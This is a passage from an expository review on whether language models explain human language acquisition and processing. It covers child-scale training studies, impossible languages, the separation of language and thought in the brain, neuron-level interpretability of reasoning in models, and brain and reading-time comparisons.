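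This comparison is less well controlled than the one with the lion, because "soon" and "you" are different words and "annoy" usually takes an object. Lan and colleagues tried to correct for the models' general preference for one word over the other, and still found that the models had not adequately learned the pattern. When they retrained one model on text with artificial examples added, it improved considerably. This suggests that ordinary text contained too few examples for that model, although they call the conclusion tentative.

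Yang and colleagues report that GPT-5.4, a much newer model than GPT-3, chose the grammatical sentence more than 90 percent of the time in every category of their test, including questions and ordinary islands. The test has no sentences with two linked gaps, so it doesn't show whether newer models still fail in the way Lan and colleagues found.

### Training on a child's share of words

GPT-5.4's scores are evidence for the text-only claim about grammar, but they can't refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, because developers train current models on trillions of words. Estimates of how many words a child hears by age five range from about 6 million to 60 million. At 11 million words a year, the rate Lan and colleagues use, a child would need about 10,300 years to hear GPT-3's training text and about 90,000 years to hear a trillion words.

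Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, kept the input close to a child's by training transformers and recurrent networks to predict the next word in 9.6 million words of transcribed speech to North American children. They then made six possible questions from each of a set of statements. For "The dog who has seen a boy did try", the correct question is "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?" Both kinds of network most often gave the highest probability to the type "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which copies the first auxiliary to the front and drops the main one. The correct type came second to last. More than 70 percent of the time, the question with the highest probability depended at least partly on word order.

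In a second experiment, Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on 10,870 pairs of statements and questions. On new sentences of the same everyday kind, the networks almost always began the question with the right word. Where the two rules led to different first words, the networks followed the word-order rule more often than the structural one. With some pairs of auxiliaries, they followed neither rule and usually began with one particular word.

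Yedetore and colleagues think these results favour an innate bias towards hierarchical structure, but they acknowledge other explanations. Their corpus was near the low end of the amount of speech a three-year-old has heard. It also left out intonation, meaning and social interaction, any of which might give clues to sentence structure. Sight can't be essential, since blind children learn to speak. Some researchers have nevertheless trained networks on video from a child's head camera to study how children might learn words.

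Yang and colleagues extended the comparison to larger amounts of text and to four constructions. Besides questions and islands, they tested reflexives, as in "The boy said the girl likes herself", where "herself" must refer to the nearer person. They also tested "wanna", which can replace "want to" in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?" They filtered the training text of their 10-million-word models to remove the sentences that would directly settle the rules. Their baseline was a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four.

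| Construction | 5-gram, 10 million words | Transformer, 10 million words | Transformer, 100 million words | GPT-2, web text | Children in earlier studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 61% | 56% | 52% | 79% | 38% at 3–4½ years, 80% at 4½–6 |
| Reflexives | 45% | 53% | 73% | 78% | 58% at 4–4½, 89% at 6–6½ |
| Islands | 58% | 68% | 82% | 95% | 55% at 3–4, 93% at 4–5 (one type) |
| "Wanna" | 77% | 78% | 92% | 44% | No comparable figures |

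A model guessing at random would score 50 percent. The children did different tasks, such as acting out sentences, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the models'.

Yang and colleagues emphasise that the transformer scored above chance on all four constructions after only 10 million words. For questions and "wanna", this is poor evidence that it learned structure, because the 5-gram model did better on questions and about as well on "wanna", even though it can't connect an auxiliary to a verb many words away. The results for islands are more convincing, as are those for reflexives after 100 million words. On questions, the standard example in the debate, the transformer stayed near chance with every amount of training text up to 100 million words. GPT-2 probably scored low on "wanna" because the word is rare in written text.

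Building in a bias toward certain patterns might close the gap. A Bayesian learner starts with explicit assumptions about which patterns are likely. R. Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths (2025) transferred such a learner's preferences into a neural network, which could then learn artificial language patterns from few examples and also learned some English syntax from ordinary sentences. This shows that a bias doesn't have to be written out as grammatical rules.

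Yang and colleagues tried three other biases. They trained one network on nested brackets before English, made another attend to words according to their distance in a grammatical tree, and gave a third a short memory that grew during training. The tree-based network did best on broad tests of grammar and improved somewhat on questions and reflexives, but not on islands. Combining bracket training with a growing memory helped with islands. No single bias made a network learn as efficiently as a child in every area tested.

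The BabyLM competition, which began in 2023, invites researchers to find better methods for training language models on limited text, up to 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences, and a model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the leading entries of the first three years. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, did best, scoring 81 percent with 10 million words and 86 percent with 100 million. Individual people agree with the expected answers a little under 90 percent of the time, and the majority view of a group does so 96 percent of the time.

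GPT-BERT was trained partly to predict the next token and partly to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. The best model trained only to predict the next token, a GPT-2 network, got 75 percent with 100 million words. The word limits understate how much text the models process, because entrants can train on the same text repeatedly. Since 2025 the maximum has been ten passes, so a model limited to 100 million words can process a billion. The text may also differ from what a child hears. Only about a tenth of GPT-BERT's training text was speech to children.

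Bazin and colleagues found that replacing speech to children with encyclopedia articles made no consistent difference to the networks' scores. They infer that networks and children learn differently, since the kind of input should affect a good model of a child. That inference is weak because researchers disagree about how much speech directed at children matters to them, and in some communities children hear very little of it. Yang and colleagues also found that their child-oriented mixture worked better than Wikipedia for questions, reflexives and "wanna".

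*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announced the fourth competition, which added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. According to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), the competition's official tests also compare the models with human reading times and with the order in which children learn words.

### Impossible languages

A theory of human language should also explain why some imaginable languages don't exist. No known language negates a sentence by putting "not" after its third word, though the rule is simple. Chomsky claimed in 2023 that language models learn such humanly impossible languages as easily as real ones, citing Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers's 2020 experiment on recurrent networks. If he is right, the models can't explain why human languages have the form they do.

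Much of the evidence about people comes from the linguist Andrea Moro. In brain-scanning experiments, adults learned real rules of unfamiliar languages and invented rules that depended on counting words. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) cites this work as evidence that the brain uses different regions for possible and impossible languages. The experiments don't show that people can't learn the invented rules. People may treat these rules as puzzles and learn them without the brain areas they normally use for language, so a model that learns a counting rule isn't necessarily doing something people can't.

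Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues tested Chomsky's claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) by altering English text. They shuffled the words in some versions, reversed parts of others, and moved verb endings a fixed number of words to the right in still others. They trained new GPT-2 networks on each version and found that the networks learned ordinary English more easily than the altered versions.

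But a higher loss doesn't always mean that the learner found a language unnatural. If a language put every group of three words in random order, with all six orders equally likely, this could add up to ln 6, or about 1.8 nats, per group to even a perfect predictor's loss. Reversing whole sentences adds no such randomness, because reversing them again recovers the original, so a higher loss there is better evidence about the learner. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) makes the related objection that the hardest language consisted of random shuffles and had no structure to learn. In the literature it reviews, models often learned impossible and real languages equally well, and the impossible languages they found difficult were more complex or random.

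Other critics question whether Kallini and colleagues made the right comparison. Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that they had not compared impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on constituents, the phrases that make up a sentence, which is the contrast linguists care about most. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) calls their ranking of languages from less to more impossible arbitrary, because no count of violated rules or similar measure supports it.

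Kallini and colleagues noted that they had used only GPT-2 and only English. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* repeated the approach with several languages, measuring how low each network's prediction error fell and how quickly. The networks learned each real language about as easily as its altered versions, and sometimes an altered version was easier. Differences between languages were larger than any consistent difference between possible and impossible ones. Chomsky's claim that networks learn possible and impossible languages equally easily is too sweeping, since random shuffles are harder for them. But the later results weaken the claim that next-token prediction favours the languages people can acquire.

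### Asking for a judgment or measuring a probability

Linguists usually find out what people know about grammar by asking them whether a sentence sounds right. In 2023, Vittoria Dentella and colleagues put the same question to three language models. The models' answers were "yes" too often, changed when the question was repeated, and had low accuracy overall. Jennifer Hu and colleagues replied that the method was at fault. When they compared the probabilities the models assigned to matched sentences, the results agreed well with human judgments.

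The reply fits evidence that a model's probabilities can show knowledge of grammar that is missing from its answers to prompts. But matched pairs also make the task easier. Bazin and colleagues report that Evelina Leivada and others object that people can judge a sentence without seeing a nearly identical alternative.

A model's probability for a single sentence can't easily replace that judgment, because it also depends on the sentence's meaning, length and choice of words. Lan and colleagues give the example of "John would like to eat a freshly made splat", which is grammatical but very improbable. An ungrammatical continuation can also be probable, such as "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". People make this mistake too, mostly when they are hurried or distracted. Lan and colleagues argue that a network's probabilities don't distinguish such slips from what it knows about grammar. A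 reasoning model can check its first answer, but then the test also measures its ability to reason about grammar.

So Dentella's results don't show that the models lacked grammatical knowledge, and Hu's don't show that the models distinguish ungrammatical sentences from merely improbable ones.

### What success would prove

In 2023 the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language. He proposed that models such as GPT-3 are serious theories of human linguistic cognition, and better ones than generative linguists have produced. Roni Katzir replied that they are poor theories of how people know and learn language. He pointed to constructions that children master but the models available at the time did not, even though the models were trained on far more language than children encounter.

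The two sides judge a theory by different standards. Piantadosi gives a lot of weight to the fact that the models handle a wide range of real sentences, which no hand-written grammar does. Katzir wants a theory to explain why people learn certain rules from limited evidence and not others. A model trained on trillions of words could handle real sentences perfectly without explaining this.

Yedetore's networks could have represented the structural rule for questions, but their training didn't lead them to it. This counts against some critics' claim that neural networks' success with language is uninformative because they can approximate almost any pattern. If a network did learn the rule from 10 million words of speech, that would show that a language-specific bias isn't necessary, though children might still have one.

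Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald (2025) argue that linguists should treat language models as useful evidence about learning, and that models, like infants, learn real languages more easily than impossible ones. The second claim now looks weak. But models can be useful evidence even if it is wrong, because researchers can control a model's training text, as Yang and colleagues did, and nobody could control what a child hears in that way.

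Piantadosi's position depends on something close to the same-mechanism claim, and the gap in training data is evidence against that claim. The text-only claim requires only that prediction produces the ability, however much text it takes. Current models appear to meet that requirement for most of English grammar.

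## Language and thought as separate systems in the brain

Language and thought are largely separate in adults. Neuroscientists found this by scanning healthy adults while they solved problems and by testing patients who had lost most of their language. If the two were the same ability, a network that had mastered language would also be able to think. Their separation in people doesn't show that language models can't think, although some people conclude that it does.

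### How researchers find the language network

The brain's language network lies mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, but its exact position varies from person to person. If researchers averaged many people's scans, one person's language area could overlap with a neighbouring area that does a different job in someone else. They therefore first locate the network in each participant with a short task called a localizer.

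Researchers locate a person's language network using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that indicate where neurons are more active. In the scanner, the person reads sentences, then lists of made-up words. Both tasks involve reading, but only the sentences have grammar and meaning, so the areas that respond more to sentences make up the language network. Researchers can then measure how those areas respond to other tasks.

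A scan can show that an area is active during a task, but not that the task depends on it. To test whether it does, researchers study people with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. A patient who can still reason is more informative than one who can't, because a stroke often damages neighbouring areas with other functions, and that damage could explain the loss of reasoning.

Earlier studies had found that language and several kinds of thinking rely on different brain systems. The language network hardly responds when people do arithmetic, read computer code or work out what someone else believes. Arithmetic and code engage the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas active during many difficult tasks. Reasoning about other people's minds engages a separate network. Some patients with aphasia can still do mathematics, reason about causes and recognise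 that another person holds a false belief.

### Logic without language

Logic seemed likely to depend on language, because people build complex logical statements from simpler ones much as they build sentences from words. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning* with 29 healthy adults in a brain scanner and two men with severe aphasia.

To test inductive reasoning, the researchers asked participants to find a rule that turned one list of numbers into another. One rule turned [5, 7] into [7, 5, 7] and [6, 8] into [8, 6, 8], which is consistent with copying the last number to the front. After eight problems, the researchers revealed the rule and asked participants to apply it to new lists. Any extra brain activity during the first stage should therefore reflect the search for the rule.

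In the deductive reasoning task, participants judged whether a conclusion followed from two statements. In one set of problems, the first statement was "If the block is large, then it is not yellow." In an easy version, the second statement was that the block was large, and the conclusion was that it wasn't yellow. In a harder version, the second statement was that the block was yellow, and the conclusion was that it wasn't large. Half the problems used nonsense words in place of the main words, as in "If the tep is ag". In a third task, which requires both induction and deduction, participants had to find the odd one out among four geometric patterns.

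| Task | Comparison | Participants | Extra response in the language network (percent signal change) | Extra response in the multiple demand network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Finding a rule against applying it | 17 | 0.26 | Yes |
| Deduction | Harder against easier problems | 23 | −0.04 | No |
| Patterns | Harder against easier problems | 17 | 0.15 | Yes |

By comparison, the language network's response to sentences was 1.55 points higher than its response to made-up words. Of the three values in the table, only the one for induction differed reliably from zero. The deduction problems activated the language network because participants had to read them, but harder deductions didn't activate it more. The harder deductions increased activity in frontal and parietal areas outside both networks.

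The two patients, S.A. and G.S., had extensive damage to their left frontal and temporal lobes. They scored at or near chance on several grammar tests and had great difficulty working out who did what in sentences such as "The diver splashed the dolphin". Yet G.S. found 39 of 40 number rules and S.A. found 19 of 25, and neither score differed significantly from those of 40 healthy people of similar age. On a pattern-completion test, both scored about two standard deviations above the average for their ages. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, they could also use gestures or sketches to convey the rules they had found.

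Two patients are enough to show that this kind of reasoning can survive severe language loss. Kean and colleagues needed people with very severe aphasia because people with milder damage might still reason with what remained of the language network. But the patients couldn't do the deduction task, which used sentences, and the pattern task required induction as well as deduction. So the evidence that deduction in particular doesn't need language comes mainly from the scans.

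Other researchers have found that patients with worse aphasia also tend to reason worse, and that repeating words can disrupt performance on non-verbal tasks. Kean and colleagues attribute the first result to damage that extends beyond the language network. For the second, they argue that many experiments lack an equally difficult non-verbal distraction for comparison, and that repeating syllables mostly occupies speech areas. However, they accept that fMRI could miss brief activity in the language network.

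The results also don't show that people could learn to reason without language, since both patients had used language for decades before their injuries. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) argues more generally that separate mechanisms in adults don't imply that language and thought develop separately. Kean and colleagues leave open whether they do. Some experiments suggest that infants can reason by elimination before they speak, but in others, children failed simple elimination tasks at two and a half.

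### Formal and functional competence

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) bases its distinction between formal and functional linguistic competence on this separation in the brain. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which also requires reasoning, world knowledge and social understanding.

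A grammatical sentence can express faulty reasoning, as in "There are twelve sweets, so the three children get five each," where the arithmetic is wrong. G.S., by contrast, could work out a rule but had trouble understanding a simple sentence.

In a paper whose journal version appeared in 2024, Mahowald and colleagues judged that language models had largely mastered formal competence but that their functional competence remained "spotty". That judgment of functional competence is now too negative for at least some abilities. For example, DeepSeek's reasoning model beat the average human competitor in a mathematics competition, though mostly because of reinforcement learning.

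On easier problems, models without that kind of training had also narrowed the gap. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models released in 2024 and 2025. The models averaged 85 percent on language tasks and 81 percent on physical reasoning, their weakest area. But the researchers used only tasks with a reasonable success rate, so we can't tell from these scores how the models would do on harder problems. The distinction between the two competences is still useful, because we can't infer a model's other abilities from its good grammar.

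### Shallow and deep understanding

If the language network doesn't do the reasoning, understanding a sentence properly may require other parts of the brain. Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) propose in *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* that the language network alone provides only shallow understanding. It recognises words, works out how they fit together and builds an approximate meaning from past experience of how people use them. For deep understanding, it has to send this information to areas that build mental models of people, objects and places.

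One example from Casto and colleagues is the sentence "The man transfers the wet glue from one piece of wood to another." A reader might imagine him scraping the glue off with a knife, or pressing the two pieces together. They propose that brain areas for physical reasoning, perception and movement help fill in such details. These areas also respond to things other than language, such as the sight of moving objects, so Casto and colleagues don't count them as part of the language network.

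Part of their evidence is that the language network responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a plausible sentence about walking a dog. This suggests that the network doesn't check sentences against knowledge of the world. If it rejected every implausible sentence, people could hardly learn surprising facts from language.

The proposal is still a hypothesis. Studies have found activity outside the language network during reading and listening, but some of these effects depended on the task and others failed to replicate. Casto and colleagues don't claim that every sentence needs deep understanding, since shallow understanding may be enough to exchange pleasantries.

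They give GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as a clear example of a system with only shallow understanding. They are less definite about what a system could learn from text in principle, because patterns in language contain a great deal of information about the world and researchers disagree about the limits of that information.

### Does it follow that language models can't think?

A popular argument against language models starts from the evidence about the brain:

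1. People can think without language.
2. Large language models are models of language.
3. So large language models can't think.

The first premise has good support, at least for adults and the kinds of thinking researchers have tested. The second is true in the sense that these models learn mainly from text. But the conclusion needs another premise, that a network trained on language can do only what the brain's language network does.

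There is little reason to think that training on text limits a model to the functions of the brain's language network. Text records the results of thought, including calculations, legal arguments and explanations of why a program crashed. When someone reads "17 × 24 =", their multiple demand network can do the calculation instead of their language network. A language model without tools has no other system to do the arithmetic, so training favours weights that produce the right answer, though it might not find a general method.

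The first premise is also only that thought doesn't *need* language. Some patients reason without language, but this doesn't rule out a system learning to reason from it. Similarly, people can find their way around a city without a map, but they could still learn its layout from one.

The separation in the human brain also doesn't show that a single artificial network couldn't handle both language and thought. The brain may keep them apart partly for reasons that don't apply to computers. Han and colleagues mention energy as a possible reason. Neural activity uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and having separate neurons for each kind of task means fewer need to be active at once.

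A more cautious version of the argument is that text is a poor way to learn logic because natural language is vague and ambiguous. Kean and colleagues cite studies in which language models did much better at formal reasoning when software translated the problems into logical notation and passed them to a separate solver. This is a reason to doubt that text is the most efficient training material, or that a language model should do all the reasoning by itself, but it doesn't show that a model can't learn to reason from text.

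The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko, whose laboratory produced much of this evidence, and her colleagues draw more limited conclusions. Kean and colleagues conclude that natural language is not the medium of abstract logical reasoning in adults. They accept that language can help people learn abstract concepts, and that writing down intermediate results can make a problem easier. Kean suggests only that AI developers might get useful ideas from differences between models and the brain.

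The philosopher Daniel Rothschild thinks the success of language models supports a larger role for language in thought. In *Language and Thought* (2024), he argues that only AI systems trained extensively on natural language can reason across many subjects. He attributes this to language leaving out most irrelevant detail. *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes, only slightly more than 30 seconds of low-quality video. A system that predicts text therefore has far less detail to handle than one that predicts video, which makes general reasoning computationally feasible.

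Fedorenko's work is partly compatible with Rothschild's view, although he presents it as opposing. Language could help a person or a machine acquire abilities that later no longer depend on it. Rothschild's evidence might also be explained by the content of text rather than its compactness, since text is full of conclusions that people have already reached. The models may succeed more because of this recorded thinking than because of the form of language. Rothschild says it is still an open question how much language shapes human cognitive abilities.

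### Language and reasoning inside one network

Researchers can also look for this separation inside language models. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues used the neuroscientists' localizer to find the units, or artificial neurons, that responded more to sentences than to made-up words. Disabling these units significantly impaired the models' performance on language tasks. AlKhamissi's team also used this approach to look for units involved in reasoning, but the results were mixed, according to Han and colleagues. The method finds units that are active during a task, but those units may not produce the answer.

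Han and colleagues instead looked for neurons that affected the answers. They wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different solutions, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =", and estimated each neuron's contribution:

$$\text{attribution}_i = (z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}) \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $m$ measures how much higher the model rates the correct answer than the other one. A neuron scores highly if its activation differs between the two problems and the answer is sensitive to that difference. The researchers selected the top 0.1 percent of neurons for each of 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning.

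Tasks in the same area shared 12.9 percent of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0 percent for tasks in different areas. To check that the neurons mattered, Han and colleagues replaced their activations with those from the alternative problem. On average, disrupting one task's neurons reduced accuracy by 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same area, but only 2.5 points on tasks in different areas. Disrupting language neurons reduced accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on reasoning. The models then made grammatical mistakes but mostly reasoned as before, somewhat like the patients with aphasia.

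Shared vocabulary could explain some of the grouping, since social problems mention feelings and physical problems mention materials, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it. GPT-2, which did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks, separated language from the rest but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning. Further controls also suggested that vocabulary was only part of the explanation.

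The match with the brain is less exact than Han and colleagues suggest. They grouped logic problems, including syllogisms, with arithmetic and code as tasks for the multiple demand network, and the neurons important for each task in the models largely matched this grouping. But Kean and colleagues found that syllogisms don't engage that network in people. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that many of their tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner. Even so, their results count against the missing premise in the popular argument, because the neurons important for language and for reasoning were largely different within the same trained model.

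Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found another kind of division in models made by their employer, Anthropic. They drew on global workspace theory, which holds that the brain does most of its processing unconsciously and makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once, including speech. They looked for something similar in the internal states of Claude models, which change from layer to layer as a model processes text.

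Their method measures how a small change in a state would affect what the model says now or later. For layer $\ell$, they averaged this effect over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is layer $\ell$'s state at position $t$ in the text, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last layer's state at the same or a later position. Combining this with the model's normal output step gives a direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the state in a token's direction makes the model more likely to output that token at some point. Typically only about 25 of these directions were meaningfully active at once, and they accounted for no more than a tenth of the variation in the model's states.

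When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", its internal direction for "spider" became active, although the word wasn't in the question or the answer. When researchers replaced that direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, replacing the intermediate concept produced the corresponding new answer 70 percent of the time.

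Other processing didn't depend on this workspace. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model worked on a Spanish passage, and asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Suppressing the most active directions throughout the workspace had almost no effect on how well the model judged grammar or classified sentiment, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero in the strongest version of the test. Its performance in mathematics fell less when it could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them all internally.

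Translation and writing sonnets suffered too, so the division between language and thought isn't clean. The method also detects only representations linked to single tokens, so it could miss reasoning that uses any other kind. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found the whole architecture that the theory describes in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that they asked Gurnee and colleagues questions, and that the researchers revised their work partly in response.

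The workspace experiments don't settle whether the models' reasoning, unlike that of the two patients, is linguistic in the sense that Kean and colleagues ruled out for people. A direction linked to a word may represent a concept that the model can express in several languages. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the English directions for "big" with those for "long", the model's answer to a question in Chinese changed from the Chinese word for "big" to the one for "long".

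## Prediction in the brain and in language models

Gurnee and colleagues could change a model's internal states and observe the effects. Neuroscientists can rarely do this with people, so they usually record brain activity while people process a text, then test whether a model's internal activity on the same text predicts it. Language models' activity predicted brain activity well, and several research groups concluded that the brain also processes language by predicting what comes next. If they are right, this supports the claim that brains and language models use the same mechanism, which test scores alone can't do.

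Theories that the brain makes predictions are older than language models. According to predictive coding, each brain area predicts the signals it is about to receive and mainly passes on its prediction errors. *Brain-AI convergence* proposes a more recent, related theory in which the neocortex (the brain's folded outer layer) and the cerebellum predict future states of the world, learn by reducing their prediction errors, and so build compact models of their surroundings. This resembles pretraining, except that the brain never stops learning this way.

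### How to compare a model with a brain

One layer of a language model produces thousands of numbers for each token, and none of them corresponds to a particular place in the brain. Researchers therefore fit a linear map from the model's activity $x_t$ at moment $t$ to the response $y_t$ at one point in the brain. They choose the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_t (y_t - w^\top x_t)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

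The first term is the map's error, and the second penalises large weights, which makes the map less likely to fit noise. The researchers then use the map to predict the brain's response to text they left out of the fitting, and correlate the prediction with the recording.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026), in *Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs’ Representations*, used scans of 49 English speakers who listened to *The Little Prince* for just over an hour and a half. They averaged the scans across listeners and adjusted the model's activity for the slow response of blood flow. They fitted the map on eight of the story's nine parts and tested it on the ninth, then repeated this with each part in turn. Each layer of the model had 4,096 numbers, but the scanner took only about 2,800 images, one every two seconds. Without the penalty, the map could therefore have fitted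 the training images perfectly without capturing any real relationship between the model's activity and the brain's.

Even a perfect model couldn't predict the noise in a scan, so many studies divide the model's correlation by an estimate of the highest correlation the noise allows. Some base this estimate on how well other people's scans predict the same response. If the correlation is 0.3 and the estimated maximum is 0.4, the score is 75 percent. A model can therefore score near 100 percent even if the correlation is modest.

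### Evidence for a shared objective

In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested how well 43 language models could predict human brain activity, recorded with fMRI and with electrodes on the surface of the brain. On two of the three sets of recordings, the best models predicted nearly all the variation that could be predicted given the noise in the data. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain activity better, with a correlation of about 0.44, but scores on other language tasks, such as judging grammar, showed no such correlation. Schrimpf's team took this as evidence that prediction has shaped the brain's language system.

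In 2022, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues looked for direct signs that the brain predicts upcoming words. Nine epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons listened to a 30-minute podcast. Another 50 people read the transcript and guessed each next word. How often they guessed a word correctly correlated at 0.79 with the probability GPT-2 gave it. In the patients, brain activity carried information about a word several hundred milliseconds before they heard it, and activity afterwards reflected how surprising the word was. The early signal is the most direct evidence that the brain predicts words. But because neighbouring words are related, activity that still reflects "peanut" would carry some information about "butter" even if the brain made no predictions.

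In 2023, Charlotte Caucheteux and colleagues compared GPT-2's representations of words with brain scans of 304 people listening to short stories. The representation of the current word matched brain activity better when the researchers added information about later words, and words about eight positions ahead improved the match most. Frontal and parietal areas seemed to predict further ahead and more abstractly than areas more directly involved in hearing. If this is correct, the brain predicts at several distances at once, and a model that learns to predict only the next word is at best a partial match for it.

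### Other explanations for the fit

Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth objected that two systems can use the same features for different purposes. Knowing whether "watch" is a noun or a verb helps to predict the next word, but it also helps to translate the sentence or answer a question about it. In their experiments, representations that transferred well to many language tasks also tended to fit the brain well, and the ability to predict upcoming words was not the only or the best explanation of why some representations fitted better than others. Within a single model, the layers best at predicting the next word fitted the brain less well than earlier layers did, although they should have fitted best if the brain and the model shared the objective of predicting the next word.

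Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues (2024) questioned these scores, using the same recordings as Schrimpf. Brain activity changes slowly, so scans taken a few seconds apart look alike whatever the person is reading. If researchers assign individual moments to the training and test sets at random, a test scan often falls between two training scans, and a map can do well by representing only when each scan took place. Feghhi's team built a feature containing only this timing information, and it outscored the language models. When they instead held out whole passages for testing, the length of a sentence and its position in the passage explained the success of networks with random weights. Adding the meanings of individual words, without their context, explained most of the success of a trained GPT-2.

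Even a careful split doesn't remove every misleading correlation. The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* describes one that researchers caught only because they already understood the auditory cortex fairly well. They would have been less likely to notice it in a brain area whose function nobody knows.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier avoided the leak by holding out whole parts of the story. They also compared how well models predict each hemisphere, since sentence length can't easily explain a difference between the two. The left hemisphere dominates language in most people, but early models had predicted both hemispheres about equally well. The researchers tested ten versions of OLMo-2 7B, saved at stages between 1 billion and about 4 trillion training tokens. The story and the scans were the same for every version, so any change in the fit had to come from what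 the model had learned.

Between about 5 and 13 billion tokens of training, OLMo-2's fit to brain activity became better in the left hemisphere than in the right. During the same period, the model began to write well-formed sentences and to give grammatical sentences higher probabilities than ungrammatical ones. It had learned to recognise correctly nested brackets well before this, and its improvement in arithmetic, school science questions and common-sense reasoning didn't follow the same curve. The pattern held for two other models, and for French and Chinese listeners. OLMo-2 was trained on much less French and Chinese, and in those languages both its grammar and the left-right difference developed later. This shared delay makes it harder to dismiss the match as a coincidence between two things that increase with training.

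The result explains only the difference in fit between the hemispheres, not the overall fit. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues found in 2025 that the overall fit starts to rise before a model masters grammar. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier also cite an experiment in which changing the content words of a sentence reduced the fit more than changing the word order. So a model's activity and the brain's activity seem to contain some of the same information about word meaning and sentence form. The linear map can't show how either system arrives at that information.

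### Reading times

Reading offers a simpler comparison, because each word has only one number from the model and one from the reader. The number from the model is surprisal, which is higher for less probable words. The number from the reader is how long they look at the word, or how long they wait before pressing a key to reveal the next one. Researchers typically fit a formula such as

$$\text{time}(w) = a + b\,S(w) + c\,\text{length}(w) + d\,\text{frequency}(w)$$

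and measure how much the surprisal term $S(w)$ improves the fit over length and frequency alone. Because surprisal is a logarithm, the formula predicts the same delay each time the probability falls by a factor of ten. If $b$ were 4 milliseconds per nat, a word with a probability of 0.01 would take about 9 milliseconds longer than an equally long and common word with a probability of 0.1.

Before language models, psychologists estimated how predictable a word was by asking people to complete sentences, which works badly for unlikely words. Oh and Linzen (2025) point out in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that hardly anyone will complete "I purchased a" with either "banana" or "cassowary", so a reliable estimate of the difference in their probabilities could take many millions of participants. A language model gives both probabilities immediately.

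For years, models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better, which seemed to confirm that readers and models were doing the same thing. From about 2022, researchers began to find the opposite. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler showed in 2023 that surprisal from larger models fitted reading times worse. The fit was best after about two billion tokens of training, and further training worsened it even though the models got better at predicting text.

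### Why better predictors read less like people

Oh and Linzen argue that current language models predict text too well to be models of human readers, and they attribute this to two kinds of memory.

The first is long-term memory. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a large model assigns a high probability to "Tupelo", but many readers never knew this or have forgotten it. Large models train on far more text than any person encounters, up to 15 trillion words for Meta's Llama 3. Models also forget less, and sometimes memorise a passage after a few exposures. As expected on this account, proper names are much more predictable to models than to people, and the gap is larger for more powerful models. In another experiment, some training on biology or physics textbooks helped models match the reading times of experts in those subjects, but too much made the match worse. Oh and Linzen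 call the evidence for this cause preliminary, since most of it is correlational.

Language models and people also differ in short-term memory. A transformer keeps a representation of every word in its context window, and these representations don't fade. When a text repeats a passage, models give the repeated words probabilities close to 1, while people guess them less accurately and speed up less than they would if they remembered the passage word for word. People also struggle to understand "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", where they have to work out which of three nouns is the subject of "ate". Surprisal doesn't account for how much they slow down at that verb. Researchers have tested the role of memory directly by weakening a model's access to earlier words. In several studies, though not all, the model's surprisal then matched reading times better.

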